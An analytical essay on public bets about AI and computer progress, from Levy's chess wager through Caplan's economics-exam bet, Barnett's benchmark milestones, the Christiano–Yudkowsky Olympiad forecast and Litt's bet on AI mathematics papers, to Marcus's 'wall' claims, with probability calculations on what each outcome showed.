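Nobody tested the bet for most of the decade. The Computer History Museum's *Levy's Bet* quotes Levy as saying that until 1977 there was no point in a formal match against a program, because "none of them were good enough". Then Chess 4.5 began to do well, and the challenges started. In December 1977 Levy beat Kaissa, the strongest Soviet program. The deciding match took place in Toronto in August and September 1978, just as the ten years ran out. His opponent was Chess 4.7, a newer version of Chess 4.5, running on a Control Data supercomputer. Levy won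 by 3.5 points to 1.5, according to Chesspedia, and lost one game.

Many people asked Levy whether his opponents had paid their bets, so he answered in a letter to a computer chess newsletter in February 1979. He wrote that Michie, McCarthy and Papert had all paid "promptly and with good sportsmanship". The Chess Programming Wiki reproduces the letter.

### What the deadline did

Levy kept the challenge open after 1978. He offered $1,000 to the makers of the first program to beat him in a match, and the magazine *Omni* added $4,000. In 1984 he beat Cray Blitz, then the world computer champion, 4–0. In December 1989 he lost by the same score to Deep Thought, a machine developed by graduate students at Carnegie Mellon University.

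No computer beat Levy at chess until 21 years after the party. He won the bet because he had limited his claim to ten years, and he would have lost if McCarthy had asked for 22. McCarthy was right that a program would eventually beat Levy, but it happened 11 years later than his ten-year forecast allowed. That forecast would count as a clear failure under Mullins's 30% rule for old technology forecasts.

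Levy's longer forecasts did less well. In the 1970s, before the Toronto match, he wrote that he would still win if the bet were extended by another ten years. That was only just correct, since the new deadline would have been 1988. He also speculated that no program would become an International Master, the rank he held, before the end of the century. In 1988, Deep Thought beat a grandmaster, the rank above.

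He based both forecasts on the view that computer chess had seen hardly any conceptual progress in over twenty years. That was a fair description, but the programs of the 1970s and 1980s improved mainly because faster machines could search through more moves, which required few new ideas about chess. Levy admitted after the 1978 match that Chess 4.7 was far stronger than he had thought possible when he made the bet. He had underestimated how quickly programs would improve, but he still won because his forecast had left enough margin for that error.

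### Caplan's bet on his own exams

Caplan's bet started with a claim by Alex Tabarrok, his colleague at George Mason University, that existing AIs could already beat most of their economics students. Caplan doubted it and gave ChatGPT his labour economics midterm from autumn 2022. He expected a C-, the grade he usually gives students who repeat relevant slogans without much understanding. ChatGPT scored 31 out of 100, as Caplan reported in *ChatGPT Takes My Midterm and Gets a D*.

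The exam had six statements to mark true or false, each worth two points for the verdict and eight for the explanation, and two short essays worth 20 points each. An A required 60 points. ChatGPT gave the right verdict on only two of the six statements. In one essay it confused comparative advantage with absolute advantage, a basic error about trade theory. Caplan concluded that enthusiasts were picking the best examples of what AI could do.

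Matthew Barnett, who was then studying AI trends at the research group Epoch AI, argued that the same D in economics was amazing progress, because ten years earlier programs could barely make sense of simple sentences. Barnett's *GPT-4 takes Bryan Caplan's midterm and gets an A* quotes the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who compared Caplan's reaction to calling a chess-playing horse unimpressive because it wins only three games out of ten. Caplan granted that a D was impressive "in some sense" but couldn't get excited about it, and Barnett proposed a bet.

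Caplan, in *AI Bet!*, set out the terms:

- By 30 January 2029, Caplan gives his six most recent midterms to an AI of Barnett's choice, which gets one attempt at each.
- Caplan grades the answers as he would a student's. If the AI gets an A on at least five of the six, Caplan owes Barnett $500, and otherwise Barnett owes Caplan $500. An A- counts as an A.
- Barnett can appeal to Tabarrok, or another economist both men accept, who may throw out a flawed or unfairly graded exam and replace it with an earlier one. If more than four exams go, the bet is off.
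- Barnett pays his $500 at the start, on terms that already allow for expected inflation.

One of the bettors grades the exams, and he doesn't grade them blind, though the right of appeal partly makes up for this. The rule of five out of six is also stricter than "A's on most exams" sounds, because two B's are enough for the AI to fail. Law exams give an idea of how much an AI's grades can vary. Blair-Stanek and Tobin (2026), in *Is AI's Law School Exam Performance Plateauing?*, report that OpenAI's o3 model took a group of law professors' final exams in spring 2025. The professors graded it on the same curve as their students and gave it grades from A+ to B.

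Caplan later wrote that he would not have been surprised by a C in 2023, a B in 2026, and an even mix of A's and B's by 2029. If the 2029 forecast means a 50% chance of an A on each exam, and the exams are independent, the chance of five or six A's is 7/64, or about 11%. Caplan therefore had reason to think he had about an 89% chance of winning a bet on which he needed only about a 50% chance to break even.

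### The 95% base rate and the winning streak

Caplan's main argument was about new technologies in general more than ChatGPT. He reckoned that at least 95% of them grossly overpromise and underdeliver, and he saw no strong reason to treat AI as an exception. A base rate of 95% means odds of 19 to 1 against AI being an exception. One reader replied that the progress of the previous couple of years was more than enough to overcome such odds. That is right only if the progress was over 19 times as likely with a real exception as with ordinary hype, which people can reasonably dispute.

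The bigger weakness is that Caplan's 95% base rate concerns economic plateaus, but he used it to bet on a test of capability. A technology can get an A in economics and still earn its investors much less than they hoped. Another reader came close to making this point, and would have preferred a bet on something with obvious commercial value, such as writing marketing copy or television scripts.

However, Caplan had good reason to trust his instincts. He told The Guardian in *This economist won every bet he made on the future* (2023) that he had won all 23 of his bets that had come due, though Barnett put the streak at 24. He described his approach as "almost always betting against drama". Earlier, when his record was 14 out of 14, he argued on Econlib that such a run almost certainly reflects superior knowledge and judgement.

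Caplan's winning streak probably does reflect skill at finding overconfident people. But if he had a 97% chance of winning each of his 23 bets, he would still win all of them only about half the time (0.97^23 ≈ 0.50). Someone who always bets against dramatic change will have long winning streaks for as long as nothing dramatic happens, and those streaks aren't evidence of whether they would recognise an exception. A reader of *AI Bet!* made the same complaint, that someone who always applies the base rate will be right at least 95% of the time and miss every transformative technology.

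At least one of Caplan's wins also depended on the bet's deadline. He had bet the commentator Mark Steyn that no large country would leave the European Union before 2020. The United Kingdom was still a member on 1 January 2020 but was due to leave on 31 January, so a deadline one month later would have ended Caplan's streak. Steyn conceded gracefully, as Caplan noted in *Steyn on Our EU Bet*.

Metaculus' *The Bryan Caplan Collection* (2024) quotes Caplan as saying in 2020 that he would "almost surely" lose a bet eventually, because he was going to keep betting. That year Metaculus opened a question on when he would first announce a loss, and the median forecast became January 2025.

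### GPT-4's grade and Caplan's reaction

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, about two months after the bet. Barnett gave it the same midterm and awarded it 66 points, trying to be as strict as Caplan. One of Caplan's readers ran the exam separately and sent him the answers. Caplan's *GPT Retakes My Midterm and Gets an A* gives the official grade of 73, which would have been the fourth-highest in the class. Most of the improvement over ChatGPT was in the explanations. GPT-4 still gave the wrong verdict on two of the six statements, but it scored 32 out of 40 on the two essays, up from ChatGPT's 13.

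Caplan reacted with "surprise and no small dismay". He wrote that base rates had clearly failed him, and called the software the exception that proves the rule. He first suspected that OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on his blog post, which contained the model answers, but knowledgeable friends assured him that the training data was no newer than the post. He then tested this by giving GPT-4 the exam for a course he had just created, so no earlier version existed. Caplan (2023) reported in *GPT-4 Takes a New Midterm and Gets an A* that GPT-4 got the highest score in the class.

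Caplan didn't concede, because he thought he still had a 10–15% chance of winning by luck. Under the same independence assumption, an 85–90% chance of at least five A's requires roughly a 90% chance of an A on each exam. In about two months, he had gone from expecting A's half the time in 2029 to expecting them about 90% of the time.

Other economists' exams gave very different results. In *GPT-4 Fails Economics*, published in April 2023, Steven Landsburg reported that GPT-4 scored four out of 90 on questions from his second-year course at the University of Rochester. ChatGPT had scored zero. Landsburg thought his students could stop worrying that AI would make their skills obsolete. That same month, Caplan reported that GPT-4 was the best student in his class. Some of that gap must come from the questions and the grading, which is a reason to distrust any single exam as a measure of AI.

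The bet does not seem to have been settled. The Guardian's interviewer told Caplan that an AI had already got A's on five of his six exams, but GPT-4 had taken only two at that point. There appears to be no public record that Barnett has since submitted a full set of six or that Caplan has conceded, and the bet runs until 30 January 2029. Early in 2025, the market page *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines* listed Caplan's chance of winning at 7%. Contracts with years to run tend to overprice long shots, so traders may have thought his chances were even lower.

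Caplan changed his mind about AI's capability more than about its economic importance. He told the Guardian that GPT-4 had advanced far faster than he expected, and that the economic effects would be bigger and come sooner. But he had expected so little that the effects could be ten times what he had thought and "still not be huge". In a second bet with Barnett, described in *Explosive Growth Bet*, he again bet against dramatic change, agreeing to pay if world output in any year up to 2043 exceeds its previous peak by more than 30%. He would pay the value at that time of $2,000 of American shares bought at the start of the bet. Hanson proposed a similar arrangement in 1990 to make up for the interest lost on long bets.

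### Judging a trend from one model

A single exam result shows how good one model is, not how fast models are improving, so Caplan based his expected rate of progress on his general view of new technologies. He expected scores to rise from 31 points in 2023 to around the A/B boundary of 60 in 2029, a little under five points a year, but the next model he tested scored 42 points higher than the first.

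Caplan could easily have checked whether AI had been improving slowly or quickly before it earned a D by giving the same midterm to OpenAI's earlier models, GPT-2 (2019) and GPT-3 (2020). Barnett's comparison with the programs of ten years earlier was a rough version of this test.

ChatGPT was also a poor guide to what was possible in January 2023. OpenAI had finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, so a model that could get an A on the midterm existed five months before Caplan bet that none would do so consistently by 2029. Publicly released models lag the state of the art by some months. For the same reason, the 42-point jump doesn't mean that AI improved by 42 points in two months, a rate that would have implied a perfect score before the summer.

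The format of the exam may also have lowered the score. It asked for "true" or "false" first and the reasons second. Language models of that time wrote their answers word by word, with no separate space for working, so ChatGPT had to give a verdict before doing any reasoning. One of its answers fits this explanation. Caplan remarked that the second sentence was the start of a solid answer but contradicted the first. A reader suggested asking for the relevant points first and the verdict last. A low score can come from how the question was asked, which is much easier to fix than a lack of ability.

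Caplan did make an error, but it is much less clear that the error explains why he lost and Levy won. If the method of reasoning made no difference and each man had a 50% chance of winning, there would still be a one-in-four chance that Levy, who looked at the trend, would win and Caplan, who looked at a snapshot, would lose.

The terms also differed. Levy's opponents needed programs to improve from amateur level to International Master standard in ten years. Barnett needed an AI that already scored half the points required for an A to gain the other half within six years, and then to earn A's reliably. Different dates could easily have reversed the results, since Levy would have lost a 22-year bet and Caplan would have won one that ended in February 2023.

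Levy's longer forecast is probably the best evidence that looking at a trend helps only if the trend is in what the bet will measure. He had followed computer chess for years and reasoned from its rate of progress, but he was still wrong about the rest of the century because he was watching for new ideas when most of the progress came from faster hardware. Barnett had learned this at his own expense. In 2022 he bet on slow AI progress, and he later said he hadn't realised that merely extending past trends implied he would lose.

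## Bets on benchmarks and mathematics, 2021 to 2026

Barnett made his losing bet together with Tamay Besiroglu, another researcher of AI trends. In April 2022 a user of LessWrong, a forum where people discuss AI risk, wrote that AI had a more than 30% chance of becoming extremely dangerous within three to seven years, and that it was time to sound an alarm. In *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines*, Barnett and Besiroglu called this claim strongly overstated and offered to bet up to $1,000 against it.

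### Seven milestones

They listed seven milestones and offered to bet at even odds that no more than one would occur by the start of 2026. They also offered to bet that this would still hold at the start of 2030, if their opponent staked three dollars for every dollar of theirs. Barnett later reviewed the list and wrote down what he had missed.

| Milestone | Barnett's later comment |
|---|---|
| More than 80% in every subject of MMLU, a multiple-choice test of 57 subjects | Guessing scores 25%, and the trend pointed to over 90% within a few years |
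| One training run that uses more than 10^30 operations, or hardware worth $1 billion at cloud prices | Training compute was doubling every six months, and he would lose easily if that lasted another 3.5 years |
| More than 90% on MATH, a set of school competition problems, without a calculator | About 80% of the problems need only routine methods |
| More than 80% on the hardest coding problems in a test called APPS, with one attempt at each | Programs could pass all the checks without being correct |
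| A gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) | He had probably relied on an exaggerated idea of how hard this is |
| A robot that washes dishes in a dishwasher and puts them away, at close to human speed and without breakages | He still thought he was right about this one |
| Tesla's self-driving software making fewer than one major mistake per 100,000 miles | Most people drive much further than that in a lifetime, and the technology was already quite good |

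A forum user called Tomás B. took the 2026 bet for $500 a side. Nathan Helm-Burger took the 2030 bet, staking $1,500 against $500, so he needed a 75% chance that AI would reach at least two milestones to break even on average. Barnett and Besiroglu needed only a 25% chance of winning, and Barnett said at the time that he expected to lose, so the 2030 bet did not show that they thought progress would be slow.

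Several commenters objected that someone could agree with the original warning, which gave dangerous AI a 30% chance, and still have no reason to take a bet that required 75% confidence. Barnett replied that the milestones fell well short of AGI, so anyone who expected AGI soon should think them very likely. The warning's writer, who had retracted it, thought only the MMLU and APPS milestones looked likely, but two milestones were enough for Barnett and Besiroglu to lose.

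The length of the list made the even-money bet riskier for Barnett and Besiroglu than it looks. If the seven milestones were independent and each had a 23% chance of occurring by 2026, there was about a 50% chance that no more than one would occur (0.77^7 + 7 × 0.23 × 0.77^6 ≈ 0.50). They therefore had to believe that a typical milestone had less than about a 23% chance. The milestones were probably correlated, since a general slowdown in AI would have delayed most of them, and this helped their side somewhat.

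That summer a Google model set a much higher record on MATH. Barnett had previously seen only the problems that people chose to write about, so he downloaded the problems and looked through them properly. Some were so simple that an online calculator could solve them. The old record of 6.9% had come from a version of GPT-2, because the researchers who set it had not trained a larger model on the task. Barnett now gave himself a 50% chance of winning the 2026 bet and a 25% chance of winning the 2030 one, exactly his break-even probabilities. In November 2022 he announced that he would probably lose, and in March 2023 he conceded and paid. Besiroglu followed in December 2023.

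When Barnett paid, it wasn't clear that AI had reached any of the milestones. GPT-4, released the same week, averaged 86.4% on MMLU, but the bet required more than 80% in each of the 57 subjects. By the end of 2024 the best models were scoring above 90% on MATH, and AI reached the gold-medal standard at the Olympiad in July 2025, so the two men would have lost the 2026 bet anyway. AI apparently did not reach the dishwashing or Tesla milestone by the deadline. The other three are harder to judge, partly because laboratories seldom publish the figures in the form the bet required. Barnett had earlier remarked on the Manifold market *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines* that he might still win if people stopped publishing results on the tests.

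In the same comment, Barnett blamed his loss on generally expecting AI to arrive too late and on failing to extend past trends. Training compute is the clearest example, since doubling every six months for 3.5 years multiplies it by 128. But only his remarks on MMLU and compute are about trends. With MATH, APPS, the Olympiad and Tesla, he had misjudged how hard the milestone was, which reading the test questions might have corrected but extrapolation would not have.

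Losing changed Barnett's expectations about AI test scores more than his expectations about AI's effects on the world. Over two years, his median date for AI scoring very highly on college exams moved from about 2030 to 2025. His median for AI that radically transforms the human condition moved from about 2070 to 2047. He still expected regulation, war and other setbacks to cause long delays. Like Caplan's exams, the milestones measured AI's capability, while much of the original argument was about its consequences.

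### Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad

Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who both write about AI risk, had already disagreed about the Olympiad milestone during a November 2021 argument over whether AI would improve smoothly or in jumps. Christiano expected fairly continuous progress in areas where people invest heavily, and he expected economic growth to speed up visibly before AI became overwhelmingly powerful. Yudkowsky thought the future was much harder to predict, and that the decisive advance might come without an economic boom first.

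They found it surprisingly difficult to turn this into a bet. Yudkowsky named several events that he thought more likely if Christiano was right, such as the world economy doubling in four years before AI ended the world. But a bet on which would happen first is hard to settle, because Yudkowsky expected that nobody would be alive to collect if he won. The only clear disagreement they could find that would be resolved soon was about the Olympiad, an annual contest for school students with six problems.

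In early 2022, Christiano published the final numbers in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*. He gave an 8% chance that an AI built before the contest would win gold at one of the Olympiads from 2022 to 2025, and a 4% chance that one would solve the hardest problem. Yudkowsky put the chance of gold at 16% or more, which Christiano later treated as exactly 16%. They did not bet money.

In July 2025 OpenAI announced that an experimental model had reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad. According to the OpenAI researcher Alexander Wei, quoted in *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad* (Willison, 2025), the model worked in two sessions of four and a half hours, without tools or internet access, and wrote its proofs in ordinary language. It solved five of the six problems. A Google model also reached the gold standard. Christiano confirmed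 the outcome, and the Manifold market on the question resolved "yes".

Yudkowsky's credit can be measured by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability he gave to what happened divided by the probability Christiano gave, or 16/8 = 2. Someone who had considered the two men equally reliable should now favour Yudkowsky by 2 to 1, a probability of 67%. Someone who had favoured Christiano by 4 to 1 should still favour him, but only by 2 to 1. Christiano had described this in advance as "1 bit of epistemic credit", where a bit is one doubling of the odds.

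If AI had failed to win gold, the ratio would have been 92/84, or about 1.1 in Christiano's favour, roughly an eighth of a bit. Both men thought gold unlikely, so they would have learned almost nothing if AI had missed it. Christiano said he would have preferred Yudkowsky to hold the more unusual view, with his own probability closer to 50%.

Christiano's Brier score on the question is 0.85 and Yudkowsky's is 0.71, both far worse than the 0.25 that a 50% forecast would have scored. In early 2022 one Manifold trader pushed the price of "yes" down from 58% to 40% and considered the trade a bargain. Even 40% was far closer to the outcome than either man's forecast, although the market was new and very small.

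The likelihood ratio of 2 comes from two probabilities, 8% and 16%, that the men chose after a few hours' thought at most. It applies to their views of AI progress only if those views imply these probabilities, which is doubtful. Christiano wrote that the forecast mostly tested his intuition about a field he had never worked in. There was hardly any trend to extend, and few people had invested in getting machines to prove theorems, so a sudden jump there would not contradict his belief in smooth progress in crowded fields. One reader suggested that observers should shift their trust by a factor closer to 1.05, and Christiano agreed that it would be reasonable not to update much.

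However, he had said beforehand that a gold medal would change his mind considerably. He would raise his probability of a "hard takeoff", a very abrupt transition to powerful AI, from 30% to 50%, and his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to 40%. In odds, those are moves from 3:7 to 1:1 and from 1:3 to 2:3, which imply likelihood ratios of 2.3 and 2, so he was treating a gold medal as about twice as likely if a hard takeoff was coming as if it wasn't. He added that he would update less if an AI won gold without solving the hardest problems. The problem that OpenAI's model failed in 2025 was number 6, the hardest by his definition.

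In 2022 a former Olympiad silver medallist replied to Christiano that an AI might win gold without much general ability. The medallist argued that existing algebra software could probably handle most geometry problems and that specialised programs could solve certain kinds of equation, so an AI might score 35 points out of 42 if the questions were as favourable as those in 2015. OpenAI's model did score 35, but Wei stressed that the company had not used narrow methods built for the task. A general language model that can write Olympiad proofs is stronger evidence of broad progress than a collection of equation solvers would have been.

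### Litt's bet on research papers

By March 2025 Besiroglu had changed sides. He bet Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, that AI would be able to do research mathematics within five years, staking $250 against Litt's $750. According to Be Giant's *Why this prof bet against AI’s math skills*, the bet came out of a social media thread in which Litt mocked exaggerated claims for AI.

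Besiroglu (2025) set out the terms of the bet on Manifold in *Will AI be capable of producing an Annals-quality math paper for $100k*. Besiroglu wins if the best AI models of March 2030 can write number theory papers as good as those published in 2025 in the *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the top mathematics journals. The AI must work autonomously, without detailed mathematical guidance, and may use up to $100,000 of computing per paper. Litt explained that this budget was a rough estimate of the cost of having a top mathematician write such a paper.

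Litt was also the judge, and the terms mention no appeal, so he had even more control than Caplan has over his exams. To address the conflict of interest, he promised to lean towards Besiroglu if the result was unclear. He also clarified that the AI would have to be able to produce such papers repeatedly, rather than get lucky once, but he said that traders should expect a "yes" if an AI autonomously proved something like the Riemann hypothesis.

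To break even on average at 3:1 odds, Litt needed AI to have at least a 75% chance of failing. Traders on Manifold soon put that chance lower. The price of "yes" on Besiroglu's market was 63% in October 2025, 56% in December and 63% again in April 2026. At 63%, Litt's side of the bet had an expected loss of $380 (0.63 × 750 − 0.37 × 250).

One trader on the "no" side argued that the models constantly made serious errors on non-standard questions, so they could hardly write 25 pages of new mathematics without a mistake. Another reasoned that if the answer was "yes", AI could match the *Annals*' yearly output of about 40 papers for $4 million, at $100,000 each. For $400 million, it could produce a hundred times as much, which the trader thought was worth more than all the mathematical research humans do in a year. The trader argued that an AI that good would also speed up AI research, so "yes"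 practically implied runaway progress by 2030.

That argument assumes that an AI able to write one excellent paper could write excellent papers of every kind. Another trader thought that only some parts of mathematics resemble chess, where machines can be superhuman without being generally intelligent. Traders seem to have taken this distinction into account. Litt's own Manifold market on the broader question, *AI outperforms humans in all mathematical research areas by 2028?* (2025), stood at 30% in August 2025. The earlier deadline must explain some of the difference.

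Just after the Olympiad result of July 2025, Litt asked whether an AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis was now clearly on the horizon and answered, "Obviously not" (reproduced in Willison, 2025). Competitors spend about an hour and a half on an Olympiad problem, while good research takes months or years. He listed long-term planning, consistency and a lack of training data among the likely obstacles, but allowed that companies might solve them soon or might already have done so.

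In February 2026 Daniel Litt wrote that he expected to lose the bet. Marginal Revolution's *Daniel Litt on AI and Math* (2026) quotes the main passage. Litt had changed his timeline for future progress only gradually, but he decided that he had misjudged what existing and upcoming models could do. Caplan had made the same kind of mistake with ChatGPT. Litt didn't think mathematics had any mystical element that would always be beyond machines, but he thought it was still unclear how well they could find analogies or develop a new point of view.

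### The results of 2026 and Litt's concession

In May 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model disproved a conjecture of Paul Erdős about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. On 20 July Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, posted a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which dates from 1939. The conjecture is that the input to a map built from polynomials can always be recovered from the output if a quantity called the Jacobian determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere. According to Handy AI, the model Claude Fable 5 found a map in three variables whose determinant is −2 everywhere but which sends three different inputs to the same output.

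On 1 August, OpenAI released *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, which presents solutions to, or major advances on, ten long-standing problems by an internal version of its next model, Astra. The company published 249 pages of manuscripts, along with proofs of all ten results in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI’s Astra solves 10 long-open math problems and publishes the proofs* (2026).

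OpenAI put the cost at less than $2,000 per problem, a fiftieth of the $100,000 per result budgeted in Litt's bet. Willison (2026) pointed out that the company did not say how many other problems it had spent $2,000 on without success. If the failures cost the same, the AI could have failed 49 times for every success and still stayed within that budget. The budget had looked like a serious restriction in 2025, but it probably no longer was one.

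Litt called the results a big deal and conceded the bet within days, about three and a half years early. He told Be Giant that AI had not yet met the terms but that he expected it to very soon. He said he had been wrong because the models gained some of the abilities they lacked much more easily than he expected, and turned out not to need others. In 2025 the models already knew far more mathematics than any person, but they weren't doing the excellent research that Litt thought a human with that knowledge would do. He had concluded that they lacked something important. He now thinks they still lack many human skills but can make up for them with their superhuman strengths.

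He had also assumed, like the trader who expected runaway progress, that an AI able to write one *Annals* paper could write any of them. He told Be Giant that this was definitely false, and that the high-quality work AI was doing covered "a fairly small sliver of what mathematicians do". In *Daniel Litt*, a September interview, Li and Litt (2026) discussed what AI still lacked, including intuition, building theories and identifying the right questions. A bet that required AI to surpass mathematicians at all of these would still be open.

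Litt's concession was a forecast, as Barnett's had been. Barnett's proved right when AI reached two of his milestones before the deadline. Litt gave up a bet he could technically still have won, while Caplan held on to one he expected to lose, so a tally of wins and losses partly reflects how willing people are to concede.

In September OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, about whether the equations of fluid flow always have well-behaved solutions, and in November Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University announced a stronger one. Between these announcements, AI made its first big advance on the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the points where the zeta function equals zero. Mathematicians knew that, apart from some well-understood exceptions, these points lie in a vertical strip of width 1. Bernhard Riemann conjectured in 1859 that they all lie on the line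 down its middle, which would give the best possible bounds on how many prime numbers there are up to a given size.

Mathematicians had been unable to rule out zeros arbitrarily close to the edges of the strip, which are 1/2 from the middle line. In October, an AI proof showed that the zeros lie at most 3/8 from that line, according to Aaronson's *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (Quanta Magazine, 2026) reports that human experts worked through the argument.

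On 20 November Alpöge announced that he and Claude had proved the full hypothesis and a generalisation of it. The proof is 17.4 million lines of Lean. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* that by the next day, independent mathematicians had used several separate checking programs to confirm that every step was valid.

Litt had named this theorem as an achievement that would settle the bet, but it fits the written terms surprisingly badly. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a letter in which Alpöge says that he had the idea of combining two existing approaches and guided the work to the right setting, after which Claude "far outpaced" him. A strict judge could call that detailed mathematical guidance. There is also no paper that a person could read. Alpöge's attempt to produce one passed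 250,000 pages, and he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop" (Romero, 2026, *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*). The October proof, which experts did manage to work through, may be closer to what Litt and Besiroglu had in mind. Still, because Litt promised to favour Besiroglu in doubtful cases, it is hard to imagine him ruling against Besiroglu after November.

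Just before the announcement, the Metaculus forecast for a proof was 2035, down from the 2040s in July. Mowshowitz notes that many users don't keep their forecasts up to date, so users probably expected a proof somewhat earlier than that, but nowhere near 2026. At a dinner the evening before the announcement, someone asked Aaronson whether an AI proof was still several years away, and he replied that nobody should be sure of such things any more.

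A sceptic could say that the earlier results came from AI laboratories picking whichever famous problems happened to be easy for machines. OpenAI chose which ten problems to publish, and nobody outside the company knows how many others its model failed to solve. Yudkowsky argued that the Riemann hypothesis is different because people had named it in advance, more often than any other problem, as a sign of dangerously advanced AI. A wager with written terms also sets its test in advance, which makes it better evidence than a list of achievements drawn up afterwards.

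The proof then moved a real-money market on another famous problem, P versus NP, the question of whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solutions it can quickly check. Within a week, the price of a resolution before 2028 rose from 5% to over 50%. Mowshowitz called the jump an overreaction because 5% had already been too low, but he had no strong opinion on the new price. He thought traders were too confident in putting the chance of a verified answer within the next 37 days at 16%.

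## Gary Marcus's claims of a wall and his bet with Miles Brundage

Barnett and Litt gave up their bets when AI improved faster than they had expected. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and probably the best-known critic of today's AI, thinks the same progress has mostly proved him right. Whether he was right depends on what he meant by a "wall", the word he made popular in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT came out.

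In the Nautilus article *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* (2022), Marcus argued that deep learning, the technique of training large neural networks on examples, would not produce trustworthy AI by itself. AI companies were relying on scaling laws, which describe how a language model gets better at predicting words as it gets more data and computing power. Marcus objected that predicting words is different from understanding them, and that scaling laws are only observed patterns that might stop holding, as Moore's law arguably had. He thought the field might already be approaching "a point of diminishing returns", because models larger than GPT-3 had begun to falter on truthfulness, reasoning and common sense. He proposed combining neural networks with older "symbolic" AI, which follows explicit rules. In a 2021 contest to play the dungeon game NetHack, a purely symbolic program had beaten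 the best neural networks by three to one.

The remark about larger models is the easiest part to test, because Marcus named abilities that should have stopped improving much. But he gave no date or threshold, and he hedged with "may" and "perhaps". GPT-4 came out a year later and did far better than ChatGPT on Caplan's exam, mostly by giving better explanations. A bet in 2022 that the next generation of models would reason no better would have lost.

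The claim that AI needs symbols is much harder to test, because so many systems could count as hybrids. In *Two years later, deep learning is still faced with the same fundamental challenges*, Marcus counted software that lets chatbots look things up as a symbolic technique. The Lean proofs of 2026 might count too, since a rule-following program checks what a neural network has written. A believer in scaling could answer that the network did the hard part.

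In that review, from March 2024, Marcus conceded that there had been "obvious and immense progress" but said the essay was about the obstacles to general intelligence. He went through about twenty of the essay's statements and marked nearly all of them as still true or still open. Many described AI's flaws, such as that it often makes stupid errors. Such statements stay true until the errors have almost disappeared, so a flaw's persistence is evidence of a plateau only if the flaw has also stopped shrinking. If a chatbot invented facts in 20% of its answers one year, 10% the next and 5% the year after, Marcus could correctly write each year that the problem persists, even though the rate halved each time.

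### The slowdown reports of 2024

In November 2024, talk of a wall spread to the mainstream press. Hu and Tong (2024), in *OpenAI and rivals seek new path to smarter AI*, reported for Reuters that the major laboratories had met delays and disappointing results in trying to outperform GPT-4. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and an early champion of scaling, told them that the gains from scaling up pre-training, the phase in which a model learns from a huge amount of text, had plateaued. Sparks (2024), in *Growing Signs of AI Development Slowdown*, reported that OpenAI insiders said the company's next large model, code-named Orion, did not reliably outperform GPT-4. Marcus wrote that these reports appeared to confirm what he had been predicting since 2022.

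The Reuters article also described how the laboratories were getting around the problem by letting models use more computing power while answering, so that a model could work through several possibilities before choosing one. Noam Brown, who worked on OpenAI's first model of this kind, o1, said that giving a poker program 20 seconds to think had helped as much as making it 100,000 times larger and training it 100,000 times longer. OpenAI announced a stronger successor, o3, about five weeks later. AI reached the gold-medal standard at the Mathematical Olympiad eight months after the article.

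The reports may well have been right about pre-training. But betting on that basis that AI's capability would plateau too would have been the same mistake as concluding from the stall in clock speeds that chips had stopped improving.

### The reaction to GPT-5

OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had said that using it was like talking to an expert with a PhD in any subject. Within hours users were posting examples of familiar kinds of errors, and thousands petitioned to get an older model back. In *GPT-5: Overdue, overhyped and underwhelming*, Marcus gave his clearest definition of hitting a wall: "Real progress on some dimensions, but stuck in place on others." By that definition, AI can hit a wall while most of its test scores are rising quickly.

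The computer scientist Cal Newport went further in *What if AI Doesn't Get Much Better Than This?*, arguing that pre-training had produced the leaps from GPT-2 to GPT-4, and that companies had switched to refining finished models for particular tasks when pre-training stopped working so well. He compared this to tuning a car instead of building a faster one. He thought refinement might raise benchmark scores but would not bring more large leaps in ability.

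Some of the evidence for a stall was weaker than it looked. Marcus pointed out that Polymarket's odds of OpenAI having the best model at the end of August fell from 75% to 14% within an hour. But that contract compared OpenAI with its rivals, so the odds would also have fallen if a rival had made a large advance. Marcus also complained that GPT-5 was barely better than Grok 4, which Elon Musk's xAI had released the month before, whereas GPT-4 had been a radical advance on GPT-3. But GPT-4 came out almost three years after GPT-3. More frequent releases make progress look slower even when its rate hasn't changed. If the best score rises by 12 points a year, each new model improves on the last by 24 points when releases are two years apart, but by only one point when they are a month apart.

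Nine months after GPT-5's release, an OpenAI model disproved Erdős's conjecture about unit distances, and the other mathematical results of 2026 followed. That October, Todd (2026) concluded in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that AI had progressed faster over the previous 18 months than almost everyone had forecast. Newport had asked whether AI was about as good as it would get "for a while", but any pause lasted less than a year.

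### Marcus's offers to Elon Musk

Marcus has tried several times to bet against Musk. In 2022 Musk wrote that AGI would probably arrive by 2029, and Marcus offered to bet $100,000 against it. With the computer scientist Ernest Davis, he drew up five tasks, of which AI would have to manage at least three:

- follow a film
- understand a novel
- cook in an unfamiliar kitchen
- write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code
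- translate mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check

The entrepreneur Vivek Wadhwa matched the stake, and other supporters raised the total to $500,000. A co-founder of the Long Now Foundation offered to host the bet alongside Kurzweil's wager with Kapor. Musk did not reply, and Wadhwa and Marcus (2022) complained about this in *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you're wrong*.

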